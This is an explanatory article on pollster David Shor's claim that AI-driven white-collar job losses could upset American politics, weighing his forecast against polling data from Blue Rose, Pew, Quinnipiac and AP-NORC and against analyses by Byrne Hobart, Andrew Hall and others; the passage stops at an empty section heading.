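# David Shor on AI, automation and jobs as a coming political shock

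## Who is David Shor, and what does he expect AI to do to jobs?

David Shor (born 1991) is an American data scientist and political consultant who works to elect Democrats. He heads data science at Blue Rose Research, a polling and data firm he co-founded. In 2026 he argued publicly that artificial intelligence (AI) will quickly take many white-collar jobs, that even modest job losses could dominate American politics, and that voters want far larger remedies than politicians are preparing.

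Shor previously worked at Civis Analytics and OpenLabs, two other political data organisations, and has advised several Democratic presidential campaigns. According to the speaker's biography in Firepit Politics' *How to prepare our politics for AGI with David Shor*, the invitation to one of his talks, Blue Rose has over 100 clients and conducts tens of millions of interviews a year. In a job advertisement, *AI Politics Fellow*, Blue Rose Research says it builds "data and AI tools that help Democrats win elections". It forecasts results, tests advertisements and helps campaigns respond to the news, and it says its work has steered hundreds of millions of dollars of campaign spending. The fellow's duties include tracking how AI affects jobs and advising Democrats on how to respond.

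Shor became widely known outside the profession for his analysis of the 2024 presidential election, which he presented in March 2025 on the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show, in the episode *Democrats Need to Face Why Trump Won* (2025). Blue Rose, then a team of about 45, had carried out 26 million interviews with some 8 million people during 2024, and Shor put the error of its national forecast at about a third of a percentage point. His main finding was that people who pay little attention to politics had leaned slightly Democratic four years earlier but had since moved sharply to Donald Trump, so that Trump would have won by nearly five points if everyone had voted. Shor also estimated that immigrants had gone from favouring Joe Biden by 27 points to favouring Trump narrowly. When Klein asked how much of this was simply anger about inflation, Shor called that a very reasonable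 explanation. His warning about AI is similar, but concerns lost jobs instead of high prices.

"People who answer surveys are really weird," Shor told Klein, and no pollster can now assemble a normal sample. Blue Rose therefore collects a lot of information about each respondent and uses it to adjust the results. Whenever the firm changes its method, it tests the new version on every past election it has surveyed to see whether accuracy improves. That is a serious check on its vote forecasts, but there is no election result to check its AI polling against, so the firm's 2024 record supports that polling only indirectly.

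### His statements on AI and work

Blue Rose was asking Americans about AI by the summer of 2025. Shor's own views on AI and employment are known chiefly from two public appearances and a report by his firm:

- A talk in San Francisco, "How to prepare our politics for AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The invitation, which bears no date, promised a short talk on public attitudes to AI and how to shape them "to be better prepared for what's likely coming". Firepit Politics, a discussion series run from a communal house in the city, counted 167 guests.
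- A survey report, Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), which presents voters as anxious about AI and in favour of government protection for workers. Its latest survey dates from 11 March 2026. It was out by 19 March, when the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, attacked it as a Democratic messaging document in ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026).
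- A live episode of Odd Lots, the Bloomberg podcast on finance and economics hosted by Joe Weisenthal and Tracy Alloway, with Shor and the writer Byrne Hobart as guests.

The hosts recorded the episode at the SXSW festival in Austin, Texas. SXSW's schedule entry, *Odd Lots Live* (2026), lists it for Monday, 16 March, with the subject "the Politics of the Impending White-Collar Job Wipeout". Bloomberg released the episode on 24 March as *David Shor and Byrne Hobart on the Politics of a White-Collar Wipeout*, dropping the word "impending". The episode description opens with an admission that nobody knows when or if mass displacement (workers losing their jobs because AI does the work instead) will come.

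Most of Shor's labour-market argument comes from that hour on stage, which readers have in paraphrase from two automated summaries. One is Rosa Del Mar's *Political Salience And Public Opinion Dynamics* (2026), an issue of a daily brief, and the other is an unsigned page with the same title as the episode, *David Shor and Byrne Hobart on the Politics of a White-Collar Wipeout* (2026). They agree on the main points, but both contain errors. The first has "Cloud Code" where Shor evidently meant Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. The second lists Black and Latino voters among those more optimistic about AI and, in the same sentence, non-white people among the more pessimistic. The summaries are fairly reliable on the gist of Shor's argument, but less so on his exact wording and some of his numbers.

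### Shor's forecast

Shor starts from how quickly AI agents are improving. An agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Shor says the time agents can work on their own has been doubling about every 112 days. At that rate, an agent that could work alone for one hour would be able to work for more than nine hours a year later, and for over ninety hours, or more than two 40-hour work weeks, the year after that.

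The 112-day doubling time needs more care than the summaries give it. Rosa Del Mar describes it as a trend of about six years and lists the benchmark behind it among the unknowns. Doubling every 112 days for six years would mean growth of nearly 800,000 times. At that rate, if an agent could work for eight hours in March 2026, its 2020 equivalent could have worked for less than a twentieth of a second. The rate may well describe a recent stretch of fast progress, but it cannot describe the whole period. How long an agent can work is also different from how much of someone's job it can take over, because a job includes work that no benchmark of this kind covers, such as dealing with clients.

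Shor also thinks that recent models became useful faster than they became smarter. The rise of "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and an agent writes it, surprised him more than anything else over the preceding year. He also pointed to Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which was roughly double what even optimistic experts had predicted, according to the unsigned summary. Revenue on that scale shows that customers find the tools worth paying for, but not whether they are buying them to replace staff or to get more out of the staff they have.

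Shor argues that most people have not noticed the change. People who occasionally ask a chatbot a question see it get slightly better each year, while those who hand whole projects to a coding agent see a different kind of tool. In support, he cites figures showing that about 60% of the public has used AI and about 13% uses it daily. If both figures are right, fewer than a quarter of the people who have tried AI use it every day, and heavy users of coding agents must be an even smaller group.

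The first of those figures has a close match in Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025), a survey that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, ran with Blue Rose between 25 November and 3 December 2025. Of 5,660 American adults who answered online, 3,382 said that they had used an AI service in the past week. That is 59.8% before Blue Rose weighted the answers to represent registered voters. For its charts Epoch AI calculates a 90% uncertainty interval as

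p ± 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share giving an answer and n the number of people asked. Applied to the unweighted share, the formula gives a margin of about 1.1 percentage points. It allows for chance in who happened to answer, but not for the oddness of people who take surveys, which Shor himself considers the larger problem.

If 60% is the share who used AI in the past week, the share who have ever used it should be higher, so either Shor spoke loosely or the summaries left out the time limit. Blue Rose collected the data, so the survey may be the source of his number but is not independent confirmation of it. The discrepancy doesn't affect Shor's argument about perception, which depends on the gap between occasional and heavy users rather than the exact size of each group.

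Shor expects AI to displace workers on a large scale, with white-collar work most at risk and driving jobs possibly affected too. This fits the strengths of current systems, which are best at handling text and code, though it reverses an older expectation that machines would replace manual work first. Neither summary includes an unemployment rate or a date from him. He mentioned a 3% job loss as a guess at how little it would take to upset politics, not as a prediction of how much AI will cause. The Blue Rose report also contains a line that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, but it comes from the script of a campaign-style video that the firm tested on voters and shouldn't be taken as his forecast.

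The only workplace Shor described from the inside is his own firm, Blue Rose. He said it has shifted its hiring away from copy editors and translators because AI often does those tasks better, while expanding its engineering and putting more emphasis on jobs that involve dealing with people. This is real but limited evidence of displacement, because the firm has only a few dozen employees, they are unusually keen on AI, and Shor described a change in hiring without mentioning layoffs. Blue Rose also still recruits writers. Its advertisement for an AI Politics Fellow, at $90,000 to $130,000 a year, asks for an exceptional writer to draft memos and policy briefs. So the firm wants fewer people to polish text but still pays well for someone who can decide what the text should argue and defend it to elected officials.

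### Byrne Hobart's forecast

Hobart writes The Diff, a newsletter on finance and technology, and is a general partner at Anomaly Fund, an early-stage venture capital firm. He also expects AI to hurt many white-collar workers, but he focuses on pay and on who gets to stay in a profession. He argued that in many careers exposed to AI, the mean wage will rise while the median outcome for people now in them falls, because some of them will fail and drop out.

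An invented example shows how AI could raise average pay while lowering the median. Suppose that ten analysts earn $80,000 each. With AI, three of them can do the group's most valuable work and earn $200,000 each, and the other seven leave for jobs that pay $50,000. The average for the original ten rises to $95,000, but the median, the pay of the person in the middle, falls to $50,000, even though all ten still have jobs.

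Hobart says that workers who complement the new data centres and software gain bargaining power as companies build more of this capital, while workers who substitute for it lose bargaining power. He said earlier office technology mostly raised the output employers expected and made idleness easier to spot, without abolishing the jobs. He thinks the United States will probably feel AI job losses earlier and more sharply than other countries because its financial and labour markets are so flexible.

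Hobart also expects the law to keep some people employed. A client who gets bad advice can sue a doctor or an accountant, so it is valuable to have a human sign the work and answer for it. Licensed professions that restrict entry stand to benefit most, and the economy could come to resemble a guild system. Medicine is the clearest case, and doctors are taking up AI quickly. Because their numbers are limited and demand for care is close to unlimited, AI would let each doctor treat more patients without putting other doctors out of work. But this legal protection does little for the junior staff who used to prepare the work for signing.

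The two forecasts overlap, but they would show up in different statistics. If Shor is right about large-scale displacement, unemployment should eventually rise or the share of people with jobs should fall. Hobart could be right even if unemployment stayed low, and the evidence would be in the later earnings of people who had left exposed occupations. Blue Rose's own hiring, with fewer text specialists and more engineers, fits Hobart's forecast at least as well as Shor's.

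### What had happened to employment by late 2026

Four months after the Austin recording, AI had had little visible effect on the labour market as a whole. EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (19 July 2026), a podcast with Jed Kolko, a senior fellow at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, described AI as already visible in share prices, investment and demand for electricity, but "not very much in labor markets – at least not yet".

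In interviews with the technology newsletter Platformer about AI and jobs, people who build and sell AI offered some reasons for the delay. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, argued that the "last mile" of human labour will be hard to automate. James Manyika of Google explained why automating a task is much easier than automating a job. Both men have an interest in calming the public, but Manyika's point is especially hard to dismiss, and it bears directly on Shor's doubling figure. If an agent can do nine tenths of a job, the employer still needs somebody for the rest, though not necessarily as many people as before.

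Forecasts of job losses still differ widely. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned that within five years half of entry-level office jobs could disappear and unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent, as Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* recounts. In an American labour force of roughly 170 million, that would mean 17 to 34 million people out of work. *Around 11 million US workers may face AI displacement*, published by the news site Semafor on 29 September 2026 (Gonzalez, 2026), gives a smaller figure. It amounts to about one American worker in fifteen, more than double the 3 percent that Shor thinks would be enough to transform politics. But not all of these workers will lose their jobs, and some of those who do will find others.

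The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards doubts that AI will create a class of permanently idle Americans, but in her Platformer interview, *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, she still called for the government to fix the social safety net. Her doubt is compatible with much of what Shor fears, since a person who is out of work for a year and then takes a worse job is not permanently idle. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, argues in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence* that uncertainty about the pace and size of the job losses is no excuse for failing to pass policies that can help workers now.

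## How worried are American voters about losing work to AI?

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, with 65% to 71% saying so in three 2026 polls that worded the question differently. In a survey of 22–28 June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% of adults expected AI to mean fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. Only 5% expected more. The share expecting fewer job opportunities rose faster in the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. In May 2026, 65% told CBS News (2026) that AI would reduce the number of jobs, and 18% said it would increase it.

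The Blue Rose report gives more detail on what people fear, whom they distrust and how much they care. It draws on four surveys, conducted on 8–9 December 2025 (6,265 people), 22–25 January 2026 (8,559), 10 March (2,716) and 11 March (6,594). The firm finds respondents through online panels of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for small rewards. It then weights their answers. For example, if a group makes up 20% of voters but only 10% of respondents, each of its answers counts double. The report does not say whether the firm weighted these surveys to match registered voters, as it did for Epoch AI, and it uses "Americans" and "voters" interchangeably.

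Most of these results should have a sampling error of only about one percentage point either way. But people who answer online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, which could make them less afraid of AI or more aware of what it can do.

### Fear for the country and fear for oneself

On 11 March Blue Rose Research asked how concerned people were about six possibilities:

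| Concern | Concerned | Not concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The government has no plan to protect workers from AI job losses | 79% | 16% |
| Young people will find fewer openings because of AI | 79% | 17% |
| AI will eliminate whole industries faster than new ones appear | 77% | 19% |
| AI will drive down wages for people like the respondent | 72% | 22% |
| The respondent or a relative will lose a job to AI in the next year | 56% | 38% |
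| The respondent or a relative will lose a job in the next year | 52% | 42% |

In the last two rows, more people worried about losing a job to AI than about job loss in general, even though the general risk includes the AI risk. With this many respondents, the four-point gap is unlikely to be chance, so the two rows cannot both measure how likely people think a job loss is. A specific cause is easier to picture than a general misfortune, and the words "because of artificial intelligence" probably prompted some people to worry. Others may dread losing a job to AI more because they doubt they would find another like it. The 56% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people expect someone in their household to lose a job to AI within a year. Much of it is probably a broader insecurity about work that would exist without AI.

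Other pollsters' figures for personal fear vary widely. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 30% of employed adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI could make their own job obsolete, according to eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good*. The figure was 21% a year earlier, according to GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). But in The Center Square's *Poll*, a survey of 2,585 registered voters on 1–4 June, about 70% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could replace them at work.

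Opinion is unlikely to have moved 40 points in about two months, so most of the difference must come from who answered and what the pollsters asked. Blue Rose's 56% includes fear for relatives, so a nurse who feels secure but worries about a son in customer service could count as worried. Quinnipiac's 30% is the best guide to how many workers fear for their own jobs, because it covers only employed people and asks only about their own jobs. By that measure, most workers think AI will reduce employment but not take their own jobs.

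### Trust in leaders and the "rigged" economy

Most people distrust assurances that AI will not cause widespread job losses. When Blue Rose Research asked on 10 March about this claim from government and technology industry leaders, 26% trusted it and 67% distrusted it, including 32% who distrusted it completely. Somewhat more people, 36%, trusted a promise that AI will raise productivity and benefit everyone, while 56% did not.

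Both questions combine politicians and technology executives, so the answers cannot show which group people doubted. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, measured trust in the leaders of AI companies alone. It found that 74% had little or no trust in them, and 24% had some or a lot.

This distrust does not extend to every technology company. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a slide deck for the climate coalition America Is All In, includes a December survey in which 78% viewed Google favourably and 19% unfavourably, compared with 29% and 36% for OpenAI. 79% had not heard enough about Anthropic to have an opinion. Google is also a leading AI developer, but people first knew it for products they use every day.

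Blue Rose connects the distrust to a wider grievance. In its December survey, 64% agreed that things in America are "rigged for the elite", while 26% said they are mostly fair for everyone. People who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 were far more likely to say "rigged" (88%) than Trump voters (41%), who leaned slightly towards "mostly fair". Blue Rose concludes from this that voters see the cost of living and the rise of AI as "one unified threat".

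The published data do not establish that. The firm asked in December whether the country is rigged and in January and March about AI, and no table shows whether people who think the country is rigged worry more about AI. The data-centre deck contains some evidence against the idea, because people were much more pessimistic about AI's effect on the number of US jobs than on the cost of living or the US economy. The share expecting a good effect minus the share expecting a bad one was −49 points for jobs, −17 for the cost of living and −9 for the economy.

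Worry about jobs also crosses party lines, unlike the "rigged" view. On the number of US jobs, Harris voters scored −53 and Trump voters −45. The parties are further apart on AI in general. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

### Optimists and pessimists

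The Blue Rose report contains two questions about optimism with very different results. Both come from a slide that gives the January survey as its source:

- One asked whether people felt optimistic or pessimistic about "the future development of Artificial Intelligence". Optimists led by 44% to 41%.
- The other asked how they felt about AI's "long-term impact" on "society as a whole". Pessimists led by 39% to 18%, with 29% unsure.

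The first question is about the technology's development, so someone who only expects AI to keep improving could answer that they are optimistic. The second is about AI's effect on society. Its published answers add up to only 86%, so it probably had a neutral option that the slide leaves out. The share of pessimists is nearly the same on both questions, but the share of optimists falls by more than half on the second. Many of the 44% seem to have mildly liked the technology without being ready to say it will make society better off.

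The firm published a breakdown by group for the first question only. It settles the point about race on which the unsigned podcast summary contradicts itself:

| Group | Net | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +3 | 44% | 41% |
| Women | −3 | 40% | 43% |
| Men | +10 | 48% | 39% |
| Aged 18–34 | +11 | 47% | 36% |
| Aged 35–49 | +6 | 46% | 40% |
| Aged 50–64 | +1 | 43% | 42% |
| Aged 65 and over | −4 | 41% | 44% |
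| White, no college degree | −2 | 41% | 43% |
| White, college degree | +2 | 46% | 44% |
| Black | +14 | 47% | 33% |
| Hispanic | +9 | 46% | 36% |
| Asian | +12 | 48% | 36% |
| Native American | +5 | 43% | 39% |

(Some net figures differ by a point from the columns beside them because of rounding.)

Every non-white group in the table has more optimists than pessimists. Black respondents stand out mainly for having so few pessimists. White graduates are slightly more positive than white people without a degree, even though Shor expects office work to suffer most. The report splits only white respondents by education, so it doesn't show whether this holds for graduates in general.

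Young adults are the most optimistic age group in the table about AI, but their optimism is no guide to their fears about jobs. Pew Research Center found that the share of people aged 18 to 29 who expect AI to reduce employment rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. They had been less likely than the middle-aged to expect this and are now just as likely. Among people aged 65 and over the share was 63%, the lowest of any age group.

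### Did Blue Rose slant its results?

ITIF accused Blue Rose of priming its respondents, or putting an idea into their heads before measuring their opinions. It objected to the description of an economy "already rigged for the elite" in which new technology would "further stack the deck". But that language comes from the report's written summary, which is addressed to readers. The survey question offered a choice between a rigged country and a mostly fair one. Blue Rose asked it in a separate survey, more than a month before the first AI questions, so it could have influenced the later answers only if the firm had repeated it, and nothing in the report indicates that it did.

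A milder version of the charge holds, because the item about the government "not having a plan to protect workers" presupposes both that AI will destroy jobs and that no plan exists. The report also does not publish the order of the questions, so readers cannot rule out that earlier items in the March survey affected answers to later ones.

A more neutral poll is the best test of how much this matters. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. AP-NORC uses a panel that NORC selects at random instead of letting people volunteer, and it interviews some members by telephone. About eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority in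 its approach to AI. That is very close to Blue Rose's 79%, although Blue Rose measured worry that no plan exists, not support for protecting workers.

The two pollsters also got roughly similar results on the speed of AI development. Blue Rose found in January that 57% of respondents thought AI was advancing too fast and 2% too slowly. In AP-NORC's poll eight months later, the figures were 64% and 8%. Blue Rose's online panels do not appear to have overstated the public's alarm.

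ITIF's other main complaint was that Blue Rose presented its results selectively, burying the near-even split between optimists and pessimists and leading with the finding that 69% think AI would be mostly harmful if it became more intelligent than humans. But both numbers are on the same slide, under a heading that begins "Americans aren't wholly anti-AI", and neither is in the opening summary. ITIF was also selective when it called the 44–41 split "actual public sentiment" and left out the 18–39 result beside it.

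ITIF was right, though, that the 69% came from a hypothetical question. Blue Rose left out the condition about AI surpassing humans in its own data-centre deck, which lists among its key takeaways that nearly seven in ten believe "AI's rise will be mostly harmful for society". In September, a Quinnipiac University Poll asked about people's day-to-day lives without that condition, and 53% expected AI to do more harm than good, while 34% expected more good than harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) poll, published the same month, also found more pessimism overall, despite optimism about scientific advances. So the public is more pessimistic than ITIF's preferred figure implies, but much less pessimistic than 69% to 17%.

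ITIF also criticized the report's policy questions and its test of a campaign advertisement, which concern remedies and votes more than worry. Oddly, it ignored the finding that most limits the report's message, which is that voters ranked AI 29th in importance out of 39 issues despite their anxiety.

### How important is AI to voters?

According to the same slide of the Blue Rose Research report, AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue. The firm measures salience, the importance of an issue relative to others, with a method called maxdiff. In a typical maxdiff survey, each person sees a few issues at a time and picks the most and least important, so they can't call everything very important. A statistical model then combines these choices into a single ranking.

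AI's low rank and its rise both matter to Shor's argument. A candidate who talked mainly about AI in early 2026 would have been neglecting some 28 issues that voters considered more important. But AI had already passed guns, climate change, child care, gas prices and abortion, according to the reading of the report's chart in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, and its rank alone would not have shown that change. Still, an issue that starts near the bottom has the most room to rise, and a year of growth does not show that the growth will continue. The Blue Rose Research data-centre deck, also from March, ranks AI 30th of 40 issues, which is hardly a fall because its list is one issue longer.

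Andrew Hall, the political scientist who writes Free Systems, looked for signs of a further rise in May and found none. Pollsters he spoke to thought that AI had not become more salient since January. He also cited an April Fox News poll that asked people to name the most important issue in their own words. Fox had no category for AI and classed only 1% of answers as "Other", so at most 1% could have named it. The question may miss some worry about jobs, because someone who fears losing work to AI might well answer "the economy" or "jobs". But the result does show that few voters saw AI as a political issue in its own right.

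Hall's larger objection is that anxiety has seldom become "backlash", by which he means negative feeling that has turned into concrete demands for punitive policies. He collected AI bills from state legislatures over the past three years and found that most dealt with matters such as child safety and schools. Those on labour were modest, for example limiting how employers use AI to monitor staff or decide whom to hire and fire. He also noted that the parties agree on broad questions about regulating AI but agree less as the questions become more specific. He expects a real backlash only once unemployment has risen noticeably and the public blames AI.

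Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers AI, had argued a month earlier that the anger was already here and that three attacks were warnings of worse to come. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) describes two attacks within days on the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, one with a petrol bomb and one with a gun. In Indiana, someone fired 13 shots at the home of a councilman who had approved a data centre, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS".

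Such attacks show how strongly a few people feel, but not how many others agree, and they may have little to do with work. The man accused of throwing the petrol bomb had written about AI as a threat to human existence. Opposition to data centres is more widespread. In the Blue Rose Research deck, 52% of people did not want them built near where people live. When the firm showed people random pairs of concerns about data centres, they chose higher utility bills 64% of the time that option appeared, and the complaint that data centres do not provide lasting jobs to replace those AI eliminates 58% of the time. Fear for jobs is therefore part of this opposition, but household bills matter more. Based on the evidence from spring 2026, Hall was closer to the truth about voters as a whole.

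A poll taken soon afterwards supports him. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June. Although 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction ranked at least two other issues higher. If expecting extinction does not make AI a priority, a general expectation of fewer jobs probably won't either.

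There was one hint of something closer to backlash. A ban on automation is the kind of punitive demand Hall had in mind. Voters opposed one in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, which The Argument describes as the two industries most exposed to AI so far.

By the November midterms, voters clearly wanted more regulation of AI, but it is harder to tell how much this influenced their votes. Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026), a survey of 3,000 midterm voters by a progressive polling group, found a 48-point margin in favour of more regulation to protect against AI's risks. Respondents chose between a progressive and a conservative position on each issue, so the survey measured their opinions on AI but not whether those opinions decided their votes. Hall would also expect agreement on a question this broad. Neither party had won the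 public's confidence on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither, as Labow reports.

Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks opinion could shift suddenly once the harm is real. He compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights nationwide, would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. That became clear only after the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. The comparison suggests that AI's low ranking may not be permanent. But the court changed the law on a single day, and everyone knew who was responsible. Job losses from AI would come one employer at a time, and voters would first have to be convinced that AI was the cause.

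## Why would job losses from AI upset party politics, and whom would they help?

Shor thinks that if even 3% of people lose their jobs to AI, it will become the biggest political issue in the world. According to the unsigned summary of the Bloomberg episode, this is because AI's benefits are spread across many people while its harms are concentrated on fewer. A bank customer who gets an answer in ten seconds instead of ten minutes gains a little but won't choose a president because of it, while the clerk who used to give the answer has lost an income and knows that AI is the cause.

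In *Seductive Salience*, an essay on the politics of AI, Anton Leicht expects AI's gains to be hard to notice. Enthusiasts usually mention faster drug discovery and software agents working in the background, but few voters would credit AI with either. A round of local layoffs is much more visible. Leicht also predicts that once people worry about AI and jobs, they will blame AI for unemployment from any cause. An ordinary recession could then set off the reaction Shor describes, even if AI had displaced far fewer than 3% of workers.

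Research on earlier automation gives some reason to doubt that job losses from AI would upset party politics. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues review it in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (2025) and note that workers have kept blaming trade and immigration, rather than machines, for their insecurity. They also point out that Andrew Yang's 2020 presidential campaign, which centred on technological unemployment, never caught on widely. But Yang first had to persuade voters of the threat. According to Shor, about 70% of Americans now think large-scale job losses from AI are likely within five years, so many people will already have an explanation when layoffs come.

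Small groups that suffer large losses also tend to get their way by organising, as farmers and steelworkers have done. Few American office workers belong to a union, and people laid off by thousands of separate employers have no obvious way to act together. Shor's 3% would therefore matter mainly if their losses changed many votes among the other 97%.

### The comparison with COVID

Shor and Hobart both compared AI with COVID. They expect AI to hit fast, scramble political coalitions and overwhelm the government's ability to respond. Shor wants politicians to prepare before job losses begin because he thinks they will be too slow afterwards.

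The pandemic was a shock that cut across old loyalties, and the government responded to it quickly. In March 2020, within weeks of the first lockdowns, Congress passed a relief package worth about $2 trillion. It could act so fast because the virus hit the whole country at once, few people blamed the unemployed, and most expected the jobs to return.

Job losses from AI would probably come more gradually than those from COVID, and many of the jobs would not come back. If the government responds too slowly, it will most likely be because no single week of AI layoffs is bad enough to force it to act. That risk still supports Shor's call for early preparation, but gradual losses make a sudden, COVID-like political upheaval less likely.

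### How many lost jobs would it take?

Andrew Hall's forecast in Free Systems is easier to test than Shor's. He sets the threshold for a real backlash at a two-percentage-point rise in unemployment that the public blames on AI. Hall calls the number "obviously arbitrary", but he bases it on research into presidential elections. Recent estimates suggest that each one-point rise in unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point. A two-point rise before the 2028 election could reduce the Republicans' share by two points, enough to have turned Trump's 2024 victory into a defeat.

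Losing 3% of jobs does not mean a three-point rise in unemployment. The official rate counts only people who have no job and are looking for one:

unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed)

Suppose the labour force is 170 million people, roughly the current American figure, of whom 7.5 million are unemployed and 162.5 million have jobs. AI then eliminates 3% of those jobs, or about 4.9 million. The table compares two outcomes. In one, nobody who loses a job finds another, but they all keep looking. In the other, half find new work, 30% keep looking and 20% give up or retire.

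| | Before | Nobody finds work | Half find work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 162.5 million | 157.6 million | 160.1 million |
| Unemployed | 7.5 million | 12.4 million | 9.0 million |
| Labour force | 170.0 million | 170.0 million | 169.0 million |
| Unemployment rate | 4.4% | 7.3% | 5.3% |

The shares in the last column are invented, but a mix like this is much more realistic than all 4.9 million people looking for work and finding none. With this mix, unemployment rises by only 0.9 points, less than half of Hall's threshold. A two-point rise would require about 11 million lost jobs, or nearly 7% of the total. Semafor reported in September that about that many workers may face displacement. If the losses were spread over several years, the unemployment rate would rise even less, because more people would have found work in the meantime. But unemployment can also rise without displacement,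 since graduates who cannot find a first job count as unemployed.

So Shor expects politics to change with far fewer job losses than Hall does. By the estimate Hall uses, the 0.9-point rise in the example would reduce the vote share of the president's party by about 0.9 points. This could decide a close election, but it would not make AI the biggest issue in the world.

The loss of American manufacturing jobs after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 is the best comparison in size. The economist David Autor told the writer Yascha Mounk that about 4 million jobs disappeared in seven years, partly because of Chinese competition, in an economy of 155 to 160 million workers. That is about 2.5%, close to Shor's figure. The losses were concentrated in particular industries and places, so workers could not simply move to another factory. Some left the labour force, and others took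 much worse-paid service work. According to Antoniades and colleagues, research on such trade shocks has generally found that they helped right-wing parties. But terrorism and the Iraq war dominated American elections in those years, and much of the political reaction to the job losses came later. A loss of 3% can clearly have lasting political effects, but the China case gives little support to the idea that it would immediately overshadow every other issue.

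Hall's threshold relies on vote estimates that come mostly from periods when unemployment rose as the rest of the economy weakened. With AI, output and profits could grow while people lose their jobs. Hall thinks voters shut out of a boom would be furious, but those doing well out of it might reward the president. He admits that the estimates may be a poor guide in that case.

Unemployment may never rise that far. Hall cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which economists predicted 6% unemployment in 2030 even if AI progressed rapidly. That would be a rise of 1.6 points from the 4.4% in the example, which is below Hall's threshold but more than a 3% job loss would probably cause.

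### Why people who keep their jobs change their votes

When unemployment rises, many more people change their votes than lose their jobs. Hall takes this observation from a 1973 paper by the economist George Stigler, and rough arithmetic supports it. A one-point rise in unemployment puts about 1.7 million more Americans out of work. If half of them had supported the president's party, and that entire half voted for the other side at the next election, about 850,000 votes would move, or a little over half a point in an election with 155 million voters. But many unemployed people don't vote and many others stay loyal to their party, so most of the one-point loss must come from people who still have jobs, or who lost one and found another.

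Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg, whom Hall also cites, offered an explanation they called "mecro-economic voting", a blend of "me" and "macroeconomic". They argued that people judge the national economy partly by what is happening to others like themselves, such as neighbours and people of a similar age and background, and less by official statistics. A nurse with a secure job could turn against the president because two friends in marketing have been laid off and her son, a new graduate, can't find work.

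This theory is the best support for Shor's 3% claim, because it explains how job losses among a small group could change a large number of votes. Hall adds that news and social media could spread the fear beyond people's own circles. But the theory also implies that if the people who lose their jobs mostly know others who already vote against the president's party, its opponents will gain few new votes.

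### Republicans, Democrats and AI

Shor thinks the Republicans have left themselves little room to change position on AI. According to the podcast summary, Trump has said AI will create a great many jobs, and Vice President JD Vance has pledged never to regulate it. Trump was similarly optimistic with NBC News in February 2026, a position that would be hard to defend to someone who had just been laid off. He compared fears about AI with earlier ones about the internet and robots, and said, "And you end up, if you're smart, doing great," in an NBC story reposted by the blog The Greek Courier (2026).

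Shor thinks the Democrats are better placed to benefit from public anxiety, though they had not yet done so when he said it. In the March NBC poll, 20% of voters said Republicans were better at handling AI, 19% said Democrats were, and 33% said neither was good at it. The parties were still almost level in AP-NORC's September poll.

Leicht reached a similar conclusion in *AI & Jobs*, soon after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. He argued that hostility to AI suits Democrats who already campaign against large corporations. He thought Republicans would struggle to match it because attacking AI would break up their alliance with wealthy technology investors, and because they are in office while AI spreads, which makes it hard for them to campaign against it.

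Leicht did see a possible way out for the Republicans, who could present AI as a trade in which the country loses some office jobs in the cities but gains blue-collar jobs building data centres and power plants. Some of their voters might even enjoy seeing urban professionals in trouble. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, has made a version of this argument. Hall recounts him saying that AI weakens "humanities-trained, largely Democratic voters" and gives more economic power to working-class voters with vocational training, many of them men.

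Office workers may not be the first to lose their jobs, though. Hall cites the economists Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla, who argue that jobs combining many tasks are harder to automate completely. A job made up of a few tasks could disappear sooner, even if each task is somewhat harder to automate. In that case Republican voters might suffer early too, and the party's blue-collar message would lose much of its appeal.

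### Where the most exposed workers live

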